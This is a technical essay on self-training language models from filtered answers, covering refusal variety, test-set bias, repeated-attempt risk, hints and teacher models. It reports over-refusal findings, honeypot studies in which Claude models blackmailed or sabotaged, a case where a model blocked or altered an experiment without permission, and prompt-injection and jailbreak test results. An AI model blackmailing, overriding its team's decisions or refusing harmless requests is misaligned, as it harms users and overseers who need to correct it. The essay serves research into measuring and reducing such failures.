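| Template refusals | 268 | 99.66% | 112 | 11 |
| ASD | 99,981 | 0.01% | 1 | 169 |

The template-trained model gave the same reply almost every time, and it refused 45% of the harmless prompts outright. It was also far less likely than the original model to refuse in any other words. This made its safety brittle. When the researchers forced it to begin its reply with the first eight tokens of a harmful answer, it stopped refusing directly and mostly produced broken text, while the ASD model still refused in a substantial share of cases.

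Variety didn't prevent over-refusal. The ASD model hardly ever repeated itself, but it still refused 68% of the harmless prompts, more than the template-trained model did. It once called stopping a Python program inappropriate and then gave the commands for it. The template-trained model had also learned from penalties on harmful answers, and its templates didn't come from a filter, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of uniform training data.

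*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of wording by replacing a standard refusal sentence with 15 different phrasings and leaving the explanation after it unchanged. The resulting model wrongly refused fewer harmless prompts, but a model trained on the explanations alone, with no refusal sentence, did better still. Varied wording helps a little, but the content of the answer seems to matter more. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces over-refusal to the original training, where models learn to treat harmless prompts that look harmful much like truly harmful ones. More varied refusals wouldn't correct that.

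### What to measure after each round

The developer should fix a set of test prompts before the first round, including some unlike the training prompts. After each round, both the new model and the original should answer them with the same sampling settings. Five measurements cover the losses described above.

1. Pass@1, and pass@k at several values of k. A rise in the first with a fall in the second suggests that rare successes are disappearing.
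2. The share of each good kind of answer, such as flat refusals, explained refusals, partial help and full help. Counting these before and after the filter gives a pass rate for each kind, and the ratio between two pass rates predicts how far the next round will shift the balance.
3. Variety among passing answers only. Each model should contribute the same number of answers per prompt, cut to the same length, because longer texts repeat more phrases. At least one measure should compare meaning as well as wording.
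4. The share taken by the single most common reply to each type of prompt.
5. Flat and indirect refusals of harmless prompts. Safety scores can't replace this count because, as *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) points out, a model that refuses everything does well on all of them.

A sample of about 30 passing answers has a 95% chance of including a kind of answer that makes up 10% of successes, but a kind that makes up 1% requires about 300. Pooling answers from similar prompts makes it practical to collect that many. The developer should stop and go back to an earlier version of the model if pass@1 has levelled off while variety among passing answers is still falling. In Chen and colleagues' run, pass@256 was still falling after the fifth pass.

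## Testing the trained model on the cases that were removed

The easiest way to get test prompts is to hold back part of the finished training set, but success-only filtering has already removed the prompts on which the model was weakest. In the 10,000-prompt example, the untrained model is safe on 69% of all attempts, but on 95% of attempts at prompts that survive the all-five rule. A test drawn from those prompts leaves little room to see improvement and can hide a decline.

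Suppose training raises the pass rate on plain requests from 95% to 99%, lowers it on disguised ones from 40% to 30%, and leaves it at 2% on hard adversarial prompts.

| Test prompts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 69.2% | 68.6% |
| Those with at least one success in five | 76.8% | 76.4% |
| Those with five successes in five | 94.6% | 98.5% |

The strictest filter turns a small loss into a gain of almost 4 points.

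Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give an exact formula for the difference between the average score on the kept cases and the average on all cases:

gap = Cov(score, kept) / P(kept)

P(kept) is the share of cases that the filter keeps. Cov is the covariance between a case's score and whether the filter keeps it, and it is positive when high-scoring cases are kept more often. Under the all-five rule, the covariance is 0.119 and the filter keeps 47% of prompts. Dividing 0.119 by 0.47 gives a gap of 25 points.

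Pan and Pan also measured such a gap in real models. They gave each model arithmetic problems, then the same problems with one intermediate value changed. One model, GLM-5.3, correctly answered 50.7% of the 1,000 changed problems, and 58.1% of those whose original version it had answered correctly. The gap was positive for all four models that made any mistakes on the original problems, but only two of the gaps were statistically significant.

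### Setting test prompts aside before filtering

The remedy is to choose the test prompts first.

1. Before sampling any training answers, take test prompts from the original list. Delete close copies of them from the training list, and keep a few attack styles or scenario types out of training altogether.
2. Have the original model answer each test prompt many times, and group the prompts by its acceptance rate.
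3. After training, have the original and the trained model both answer every test prompt again.
4. Report each group separately, with the average pass rate and the share of prompts that have no failure in a fixed number of attempts.

Hard prompts need oversampling because a random sample of 500 from the example would include only about 50 hard adversarial ones. Drawing 300 from each of the three groups measures them all well, and the developer can still calculate an overall average by weighting each group's result by its share of the original list.

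Step 3 requires new attempts from the original model because some prompts end up in the hardest group by bad luck. In the example, 1,137 prompts fail all five attempts, and about 233 of them are disguised prompts that the model passes 40% of the time. The original model would pass about 10% of new attempts at this group. If the developer used the first failures as the "before" score, a model that had learned nothing would appear to improve from 0% to about 10%.

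Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, found this effect when they tested Qwen3-8B twice on competition mathematics problems, with no training in between. The model made 128 attempts at each problem in each test. Of the 25 problems with no correct answer in the first test, seven (28%) had at least one in the second and so looked newly solved.

Small safety tests are also unreliable. When Xu and colleagues tested a model on ten prompts, self-training appeared to lower its rate of refusing harmful requests by 10 points. The drop disappeared with 50 prompts. Repeated measurements then gave drops of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, so the team concludes only that any real change was smaller than about 11 points.

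### Counting the worst of several attempts

A model that is safe on most attempts can still fail on many prompts if people keep trying. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success.

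If every scenario had carried the same 0.56% risk, about 27 would have failed at least once. The failures were therefore concentrated in particular scenarios, which developers can study. (The attacker had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models, so this was a harsher test than most real use.)

Repeating a harmful request can expose failures even without a clever attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which a model responded to 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with the wording unchanged. Manual inspection found at least one harmful response for about 42% of the requests.

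As with the all-five rule, the result depends on how failures are spread across prompts as well as on the average failure rate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate this spread from a limited number of attempts. They assume that the failure rates of individual prompts follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, a and b. For a large number of attempts N, the share of prompts with no failure is then approximately

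Γ(a + b) / Γ(b) · N^(−a)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. If a is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the share of prompts with no failure. This method used 100 attempts per prompt to predict the result of 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler estimate. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. In one comparison, the attack that was weaker on a single attempt was stronger by the fifteenth.

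*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, recommends fixing the number of attempts in advance and reporting per-attempt and cumulative results with confidence intervals. Otherwise a developer could stop at whichever number of attempts makes the results look best.

The per-attempt average is still necessary for hard prompts. If training raised the pass rate on a prompt from 2% to 30%, the chance of five safe answers in a row would still be 0.2%, so a worst-of-five score would barely show the improvement.

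The checker's mistakes also accumulate, as they do under the all-five rule. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers will flag at least one answer on 63% of prompts where all 100 answers are safe, so someone should read the flagged answers before counting them as failures.

### Reweighting the cases that remain

A developer who kept only the filtered prompts can try to correct for the missing ones with inverse-probability weighting, which weights each kept prompt by one divided by its probability of being kept. If the filter requires only one success in five attempts, a hard adversarial prompt has a 9.6% chance of being kept. Each of the 96 hard prompts kept from the original 1,000 then counts as 10.4 prompts, which brings their total weight back to about 1,000. The weighted pass rate of the untrained model returns to 69%, the correct figure for the full set.

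Weighting works less well under the all-five rule. Each of the 31 disguised prompts that are kept counts as about 98 prompts, but no hard adversarial prompts are kept, so there are none to weight. The weighted pass rate is 77%, still 8 points too high. *When Edit Localization Amplifies Relative Selection Bias* (2026) formally defines its weights on the assumption that every case has some chance of inclusion. In practice a small chance isn't enough, because the developer needs at least one kept example from each group.

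Large weights also make the estimate noisy. After weighting, the 4,673 prompts that passed the all-five rule carry about as much information as 269 equally weighted prompts, because the estimate depends so heavily on those 31.

The method can fail without warning if prompts in the same group differ in ways the developer hasn't measured. If the model always handles some disguised prompts and never handles the rest, only the ones it handles will survive filtering, and weighting them up to represent the whole group will give a pass rate of 100%. Pan and Pan had a milder version of this difficulty. They weighted their problems by the number of steps that could be changed, a rough measure of how hard each problem was, but this removed only 23% to 34% of the gap.

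A developer can apply the same weights during training so that rare successes on hard prompts count for more, but this also gives more weight to false passes, which are concentrated on hard prompts. In the 10,000-prompt example with a 1% false-pass rate, weights that restore the original mix of prompts raise the share of false passes in the training data from 0.45% to 5.4%.

### Self-training rarely improved the hardest problems

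The clearest results from a test grouped in this way come from mathematics. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds of 256 problems each and tested it on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions that were not in the training data. They combined 11 separate tests of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts at each problem. The untrained model never solved 10 of the problems, solved 12 between one and five times, and solved the other 38 more often.

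The experiment compared success-only filtering based on an answer key, filtering by majority vote, and training on correct solutions from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The last three columns below count the problems on which the trained model did significantly better than the untrained one. Ranges cover three training runs.

| Training answers | Change in accuracy (points) | Of 10 never solved | Of 12 solved 1–5 times | Of 38 solved more often |
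|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers, answer key | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Own answers, majority vote | −1.5 to +3.3 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 3–17 |
| Larger model's answers, answer key | +13.0 to +15.8 | 2–4 | 6–7 | 25–26 |

With success-only filtering, the model improved on only 2 of the 22 problems that it rarely or never solved before training. Training on the larger model's solutions improved it on 8 to 11. The larger model's solutions also helped more on every other kind of problem, but in a statistical analysis, their advantage on the 22 was greater than expected from this general advantage. On the 10 problems that the untrained model never solved, the difference between the methods was too small to be conclusive.

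The number of training examples probably doesn't explain the difference. In the first round, 220 examples came from the model's own answers and 247 came from the larger model's.

Average accuracy also obscured losses on individual problems. Xu and colleagues tested the models on 1,163 easier problems, chosen because the untrained model solved them some of the time. After training with the answer-key filter, average accuracy was 5.6 points higher, but the model had stopped reliably solving 106 problems that it used to solve more than half the time. Repeated tests of an untrained model typically produced about 8 such losses by chance.

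These findings support the worry that filtering leaves a model's existing weaknesses in place, at least for short training runs in mathematics. The training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and all the results come from one model. Xu and colleagues caution that longer or larger runs might do better.

### What *Teaching Claude Why* found

The most detailed alignment evidence comes from Anthropic's honeypot experiments. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in simulated situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of the tests on average. The researchers then trained it on several datasets and tested it again.

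| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | — | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered for good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, answered under added instructions and filtered | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger version of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice conversations | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice conversations without the final rewrite | not given | 19% |

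The first honeypot dataset used the model's ordinary responses. The second used responses the model generated with added instructions, which the researchers removed before training. The most effective version of these instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, be open about its actions and stay within established rules. The model could argue against a rule it thought unjust, but it had to leave the final decision to people.

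Both datasets excluded transcripts in which the model took the unethical option, so removing bad conduct can't explain the difference between 15% and 3%. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the difference to what the remaining responses contained. Without the added instructions, the model often just ignored the chance to misbehave. With them, it was more likely to discuss its values and explain why the unethical option was wrong. (This explanation appeared in the response itself, since the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning.)

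The gap may also exist because the added instructions led the model to behave well in scenarios where it usually misbehaved, so more of those difficult scenarios passed the filter. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results. This rules out dataset size as the explanation, but the two datasets could still have contained different scenarios.

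The advice conversations are cleaner evidence that content matters. In them, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself has no opportunity to misbehave. Claude wrote the scenarios, revised the prompts and answered them under added instructions. A new instance of Claude then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave.

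Skipping the prompt revision raised the misalignment rate only to 2%, which was within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no added training. That comparison used the same prompts, so the difference came from the answers. A filter for bad conduct alone would probably have accepted both versions of the answers.

The advice conversations and the larger honeypot dataset looked equally good on the honeypot test, but not in a broader automated audit with situations unlike the training data. Training on honeypots didn't reduce misalignment in this audit, whereas the model trained on advice conversations had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. A similar pattern appeared in Anthropic's released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail in the original test, but it misbehaved far more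 often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

*Teaching Claude Why* also looks at what happens when a whole kind of training data is missing. Most of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats without tools, and the researchers think this gap was largely responsible for the model's misconduct as an agent. They tested this by adding tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to chat-based training exercises. The model's honeypot scores improved faster, even though the users' requests stayed the same and the model never needed the tools.

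Data that looked nothing like the test also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The gaps in the training data came from the developers' choice of data, not from a filter. Still, the results suggest that missing examples can leave a model weak, and that the data that fixes this doesn't always have to resemble the missing cases.

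Most of these experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the researchers say their tests can't rule out other failures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one of their simulations, an agent had to run an AI experiment it had already objected to. Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 0% on the original misalignment tests, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 22% to 61%. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues had also developed the scenario partly by testing it on Opus 4.5, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the model would do this in normal use. But it shows that a model with a perfect score on one set of scenarios can still have frequent problems in another.

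Anthropic kept its later tests more separate from training. Except where marked, the alignment tests for Claude Opus 5 didn't reuse the tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs from its training. They included an audit built on about 1,600 scenario descriptions, in which another model scored every conversation for several dozen kinds of behaviour.

### Choosing a model by its test score

A carefully chosen test set can still give inflated results if the developer uses it to pick the best of several models. If four models each pass half the time on average and are tested on 16 prompts, each score has a standard deviation of about 12.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the four scores will be about 13 points too high on average. With 256 prompts, the excess is about 3 points. The problem is worst for hard prompts, because a developer usually has few of them.

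Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured it in systems that rewrite a model's instructions without changing its weights, so its figures don't apply directly to success-only filtering. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions. The system tested them on a small selection set and adopted the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang then tested the final instructions on 600 separate items.

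The final selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the separate items with 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256. These ranges cover four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each.

The systems could report progress when there was none. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-4B started with instructions that already worked well and used 16 selection items. The reported gains were 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another, but accuracy on items not used for selection fell by 2.2 points on the first task and didn't change on the second.

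*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) calculates how much apparent progress chance can produce. If a system tries 99 changes that make no difference, it will accept about four of them on average. Its reported score will rise by about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the measurement error, but the expected gain on a separate test is zero.

Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting changes, but over whole runs none reliably did better than adopting any version with a higher score. A final test of the first and last instructions on 64 unused items was a better way to measure progress. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many real improvements, and detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

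The same precaution makes sense for anyone comparing filters, training rounds or saved versions of a model. They can use one set of removed prompts to choose among them and a second set, unused until the end, to measure the result. Both sets need enough prompts from the hardest group.

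## Getting good answers to prompts that had none

A prompt with no passing answer may need more attempts. At 95% confidence, the acceptance rate could still be as high as 45% after five failures in five attempts, but only about 3% after 100 failures in 100 attempts. The upper limit after n straight failures is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

A developer can start by sampling more attempts, since these are still the model's own answers. If that isn't enough, the developer can give the model a hint, add temporary instructions, rewrite its answers, or get answers from a stronger model or a person. These options are ordered roughly from the smallest departure from the model's own behaviour to the largest, though a hint that contains a whole solution can change an answer more than a general instruction does.

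### How many attempts to make

Getting one success takes 1/α attempts on average. Getting a 95% chance of at least one takes ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α) attempts, which is about 3/α when α is small.

| Acceptance rate | Average attempts for one success | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 14 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 149 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,995 |

In the invented set of 10,000 prompts, 1,137 had no success in five attempts. Suppose the developer allows up to 100 more attempts at each of these and stops at the first success. Practically all of the 233 disguised prompts and about 784 of the 904 hard ones would get an example. This would take about 39,800 attempts on top of the original 50,000, but the disguised prompts would need fewer than 600 of them. A short second batch would therefore add few attempts and recover most of the prompts that failed by bad luck.

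More sampling is less worthwhile for the hard prompts, because if the criterion passes 1% of bad answers, about half of those 784 new examples would be bad. It makes sense only while good answers are clearly more common than false passes.

Zelikman and colleagues found in *STaR* that making the sampling more random to find more correct answers consistently led to worse models, because more of the correct answers came with incorrect reasoning. In arithmetic, the written working eventually became meaningless.

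A developer also has to decide how to divide the extra attempts among questions. Tong and colleagues set a target number of correct answers for each question. In *DAST*, Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead sort questions into four levels, from easy to unsolved, by the share of sampled answers that are correct, and make more attempts at the three harder levels. They also show the model worked examples from the same level as the question, favoring longer ones because the model's answers to hard questions tended to be too short. They repeat the process in each round of training.

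With Llama 3.1 8B, this beat ordinary self-training on comparable or larger amounts of data. The extra attempts helped more than the longer examples, but matching the examples to the question still mattered. Accuracy on tests similar to the training data was 41.9% with matching, compared with 35.6% to 38.9% when every example came from a single level. Xue and colleagues also found that, at a fixed dataset size, a balanced mix of levels worked better than one with more hard questions. They suspect that too many hard examples damage performance on easy questions. All of these experiments used mathematics.

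For alignment data, the developer has to check for the kind of answer it wants, because refusals also pass the safety classifier. In 1% of its attempts at the phishing prompt, the model wrote the novelist's scene without a usable email, so 299 attempts would give a 95% chance of getting at least one such scene. But refusals are 19 times as common, so a program that stops at the first passing answer will nearly always stop at a refusal.

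### Hints and partial solutions

A hint is extra information that the model sees while producing training answers but won't have in use. The earliest version for language models was in *STaR*, where Zelikman and colleagues marked the correct answer in the prompt and asked the model for reasoning that led to it. They called this rationalisation. If the model reached that answer, they removed the mark and trained on the reasoning as if the model had produced it unaided.

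Rationalisation raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 72.5%. The share of training questions with a usable answer rose from 70% to 87%, and half of that increase came directly from hinted answers. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. Hints supplied solutions to only 0.5% of the GSM8K training questions, and the version with hints ran for ten more rounds, so the hints may not have caused the gain.

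The typical failure is an argument written backwards from the answer. Zelikman and colleagues found correct answers whose reasoning only asserted that the chosen option fitted the question. With five options, a model also guesses correctly about 20% of the time, so checking answers against the key can't remove such reasoning.

Later methods usually reveal part of a solution instead. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with the competition problem of finding the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. These numbers equal b + 7 and 9b + 7, and a weak hint might suggest rewriting them this way. A strong hint would add that 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, leaving only the divisors of 56 to find. Neither hint gives the answer, 70.

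The main decision is how much to reveal to the model. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) gave three Qwen3 models full worked solutions to mathematics problems that each model had failed 12 times. The models then succeeded in 41% to 64% of new attempts, compared with 0% to 3% without the solution. A worked solution to a different problem made almost no difference. A filter that checks final answers would keep all of the improved answers, but judges found that a third of them closely copied the solution and only 46% were self-contained.

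Full solutions can also be poor guides during training. In self-distillation, a model learns to match the word probabilities of a copy of itself that sees extra information. *PreSO* (2026) reports that giving the copy hints raised accuracy from roughly 14% to above 16%, while giving it full solutions lowered accuracy to 2–3%. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, suggests as a general rule that information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution, because the model may memorise it.

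Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how heavily an answer depends on a hint. Their hint reliance, ρ, is the average over correct hinted answers of

ln [ p(answer | prompt and hint) / p(answer | prompt) ]

It is near zero if the model would have been about as likely to write those answers without the hint. If the model succeeds with probability p_h with the hint and p without it, then

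p ≥ p_h · e^(−ρ)

For example, if a model succeeds half the time with a hint and its reliance is 3, it must already succeed at least 2.5% of the time without the hint. The same formula shows why the hardest prompts are difficult to repair. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts unaided and half the time with a hint, reliance is at least 6.2, however good the hint is. The inequality describes the model before it trains on the hinted answers, so experiments are needed to determine whether low reliance leads to better learning.

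Xia and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning. Whenever every attempt at a problem failed, a second model read one of the failed attempts and the reference solution, then wrote four hints. Training rewarded this second model for hints that produced a mix of successes and failures with low reliance on the hints. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 44.2% on six mathematics tests, compared with 42.7% when the reward ignored reliance and 41.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Each training step took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as an ordinary one.

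The reliance penalty also produced shorter, more general hints. For one geometry problem, the hint produced with the penalty was 18 words long and suggested introducing a parameter and then eliminating it. The model succeeded in 13% of attempts. Without the penalty, a 108-word hint set up the equations, and the model succeeded in 38% of attempts. A general-sounding hint can still give too much away. In another published example, the hint places the result "just above 25", and the correct answer is 25.

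Developers therefore need to check hints for leaks. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) distinguishes direct leaks, which state the answer, from equivalent leaks, which state something that determines the answer. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a method that uses a model to rewrite each solution so it ends before the final step, then searches the rewritten text for the answer. A text search would catch "25" but miss "the square of five", so a person or a model has to look for equivalent leaks.

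### Do hinted answers help the model without hints?

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested hints on problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times. They let each of those attempts run to 32,000 tokens, because a tighter limit can make an easy problem look unsolvable. For each problem, they tried opening passages of different lengths from a reference solution as hints and chose the shortest that led to at least one success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on an equal mix of hinted and unhinted versions of the problems.

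The table compares this method with three others. The hard problems were also the training problems, and the models had no hints during testing.

| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, no hints | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, half hinted | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
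| Fine-tuning on the hint and a successful continuation | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% |
| Fine-tuning on full reference solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% |

The method in the fourth row is the closest to success-only filtering. The model trained this way did better than the untrained model on the hard problems but scored 10 points lower on AIME. Its training text included the opening passage, which came from someone else's solution, so the model also learned to imitate an unfamiliar style.

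Hints mattered most when easy problems dominated the data. After Qu and colleagues added 1,000 easy problems to 256 hard ones, a model trained by reinforcement learning without hints solved 2.2% of the hard problems in one attempt, while one trained with hints solved 14.0%. The model trained without hints kept improving on problems it could already solve but made little progress on the others.

The wording around the hint also affected what the model learned. When Qu and colleagues told the model to continue without repeating or referring to the partial solution, it did better on hinted problems and worse on unhinted ones. They think restating the early steps helps the model learn to reach them by itself. If so, a developer who deletes every restatement to tidy the training data could remove useful material.

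Fine-tuning can benefit from hints too, as Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, found. They ran a 30-billion-parameter model on 2,500 competition problems while a tutor, a stronger model with a reference solution, checked its progress. When the model got stuck, the tutor went through three steps:

1. It cut the attempt back to the last useful paragraph.
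2. It inserted a hint written in the model's own style.
3. It let the model continue, giving stronger hints if progress didn't resume and weaker ones if it did.

The weakest hints named only the next goal. The strongest carried out the step on which the model was stuck.

The larger model solved 768 problems unaided and another 1,362 with hints, which raised coverage from 31% to 85%. Mahdavi and colleagues then removed defective examples and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the rest. It scored 64.4% on AIME problems, compared with 59.9% for a model trained only on the 768 unaided successes. On proofs, it averaged 1.15 out of 7 against 1.04, a difference that could be due to chance. The hinted dataset was more than twice as large, but size alone probably doesn't explain the AIME gain, since training on all 2,500 unedited attempts, including the failures, gave only 60.6%.

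Too many hints made the trained model finish fewer proofs properly. In 238 of the accepted attempts, the tutor had given the strongest hints without any measurable progress. Removing most of these attempts barely changed the scores, but the trained model then properly finished 927 of 1,440 test proofs, up from 820. Training with hints also led the model to write hint-like passages in about 31% of its proofs, while models trained without hints wrote none.

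Testing whether hints help requires a comparison without them. In Qiu and Agarwal's self-distillation experiments, the model often learned as much from a copy of itself given only the problem as from one also given the solution. The largest gains came when the copy supplied its word probabilities with extended thinking on, while the model learning from it wrote its answers with extended thinking off.

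Alignment prompts rarely come with reference solutions, so a hint has to describe what a good answer would contain. For the novelist, the hint could be to show the victim's reaction to the email and paraphrase the message. The model then writes the scene, and the developer checks it and removes the hint from the prompt.

### Temporary instructions

Unlike a hint, which applies to one prompt, a single instruction can be used for thousands. For requests like the phishing prompt, the instruction might be to meet the legitimate purpose and leave out anything that someone could use to deceive a real person. The developer samples answers with this instruction, filters them, and trains on the remaining answers with the instruction removed. This method needs no reference solutions and often only one attempt per prompt, so it takes much less compute than drawing hundreds of samples.

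The refusal steering in *ThinkSafe* is the best-tested alignment example. It can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, and it makes the model even less likely to write the scene the novelist wants.

This method typically fails by leaving traces of the instruction in the answers, as happened in the special-casing experiment. Telling the model to hide them isn't reliable. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that marking hints as secret and ordering the model never to mention them didn't work. A developer should search the kept reasoning for phrases such as "the hint" or "I was told to", then read a sample for less obvious traces.

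### Rewriting an answer

In rewriting, a model edits a failed or merely adequate answer according to written guidance, and the developer applies the success criterion again. This usually takes one or two more generations per prompt, plus the check. Rewriting can also improve answers that already pass, as the final rewrite in *Teaching Claude Why* did.

An editor may fix the conclusion without fixing the reasoning that led to it. If a model replaces the phishing email with a paraphrase, the reasoning may still contain a plan for a convincing email, and later paragraphs may refer to details that were removed. The reasoning needs rewriting too, or the model should produce new reasoning from the point where the original went wrong.

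Mahdavi and colleagues found 98 examples that a model had damaged while shortening them, and a few others with misplaced reasoning or an answer to the wrong problem. Removing 121 defective examples, about 6% of the dataset, raised AIME accuracy from 61.5% to 64.4% and the number of proofs scoring at least 6 out of 7 from 25 to 41.

### Answers from a stronger model or a person

If the model can't produce a good answer even with help, the developer can send the prompt to a stronger model or an expert, which can supply knowledge the original model lacks. In Xu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a larger model's solutions helped far more than the trained model's own successes did.

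The cost depends on the prompt. A stronger model may need only one attempt, but expert time is expensive, and Qu and colleagues consider it too expensive for the long reasoning that current models learn from. The main risk is that the new answers don't match the model's own style. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on reference solutions, many of them written by people, its AIME accuracy fell by 14 points, although short passages from the same solutions worked well as hints.

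The damage also depends on the model. For comparison, Xia and colleagues tested a method that adds a solution from DeepSeek-R1 to each group of attempts during reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way averaged 14.7% on the mathematics tests, down from 17.8% before training. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 37.8% to 41.7%, slightly higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

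An expert's answer can be more useful as a hint than as a training example. For a request about self-harm, a counsellor could list what a supportive reply should include, the model could write the reply, and the counsellor could check it. This keeps the model's usual style and takes less of the expert's time. However, the evidence for this approach comes from mathematics.

### Safety prompts that are too easy for the teacher

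A stronger model can also recognise a harmful request so easily that it writes a generic refusal, which teaches the smaller model little about less obvious requests. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 harmful requests harder until their teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave an unsafe answer to each. They then asked the teacher to explain the request's aim, how the wording hid it, and why a model should decline, before writing a refusal.

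They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on several versions of the data. The last column gives the share of harmful test prompts that got unsafe responses, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Training prompts | Training answers | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.7% |
| Harder | Refusal only | 62.6% |
| Harder | Refusal and two of the three explanations | 30–34% |
| Original | Refusal and all three explanations | about 21% |
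| Harder | Refusal and all three explanations | 6.7% |

Training on harder prompts reduced unsafe responses by about 14 points when the answers included full explanations, but barely helped when the answers were bare refusals. A dataset that covers every difficult prompt can still teach a model little if its answers are short refusals, because these don't show what made the prompts harmful.

The method has drawbacks. Its 1,000 training prompts are all harmful, and the main tests of usefulness cover mathematics, science and general knowledge, so they don't measure how often the trained models refuse harmless requests. The smallest Qwen3 model also lost 10 points on GSM8K, and the next smallest lost 4. Shen and colleagues suspect that the teacher's reasoning style didn't suit these models. A model of similar size that had already trained on DeepSeek's reasoning gained 2 points, which supports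 this explanation.

### When to drop a prompt

Some prompts have no good answer because something is wrong with the prompt, its label or the criterion. Trying harder to get good answers to these prompts can make the data worse. In one CommonsenseQA question, Billy bought coffee while waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the task is to choose where he might have been. The options include an airport and a train station, but only the train station is marked correct. A model given that answer as a hint will write a justification for an arbitrary choice, and the filter will keep it.

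A developer should first check whether any of the answers marked wrong were actually correct. Qiu and Agarwal had judges re-examine a sample of answers that an automatic checker had rejected. Depending on the model, the judges considered 16% to 65% of the unambiguous ones correct. If several good solvers agree with one another but not with the answer key, the key may be wrong.

Developers should keep an ambiguous alignment prompt unless reviewers can't agree on what a good reply would do. For example, someone who asks how to get rid of a neighbour's dog may want help with the barking or may want to hurt the animal. A good reply could ask what the person means or suggest harmless ways to deal with the problem. If the criterion accepts only full help or a refusal, developers should change it.

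If a label is wrong, the developer should usually correct it. When a harmless prompt is marked as harmful, the filter will reject every helpful answer, and steering the model towards refusal will create an example of over-refusal. After correcting the label, the developer should rerun the filter on the saved attempts, which may already include good answers.

A prompt has no acceptable answer when its requirements conflict. Suppose a user asks for a child's medicine dose without giving the child's weight, and the criterion requires an exact dose with no follow-up questions. The developer should drop the prompt if nobody can change the criterion. Most harmful requests don't have this problem, because a refusal is nearly always acceptable even when a more helpful answer is hard to find.

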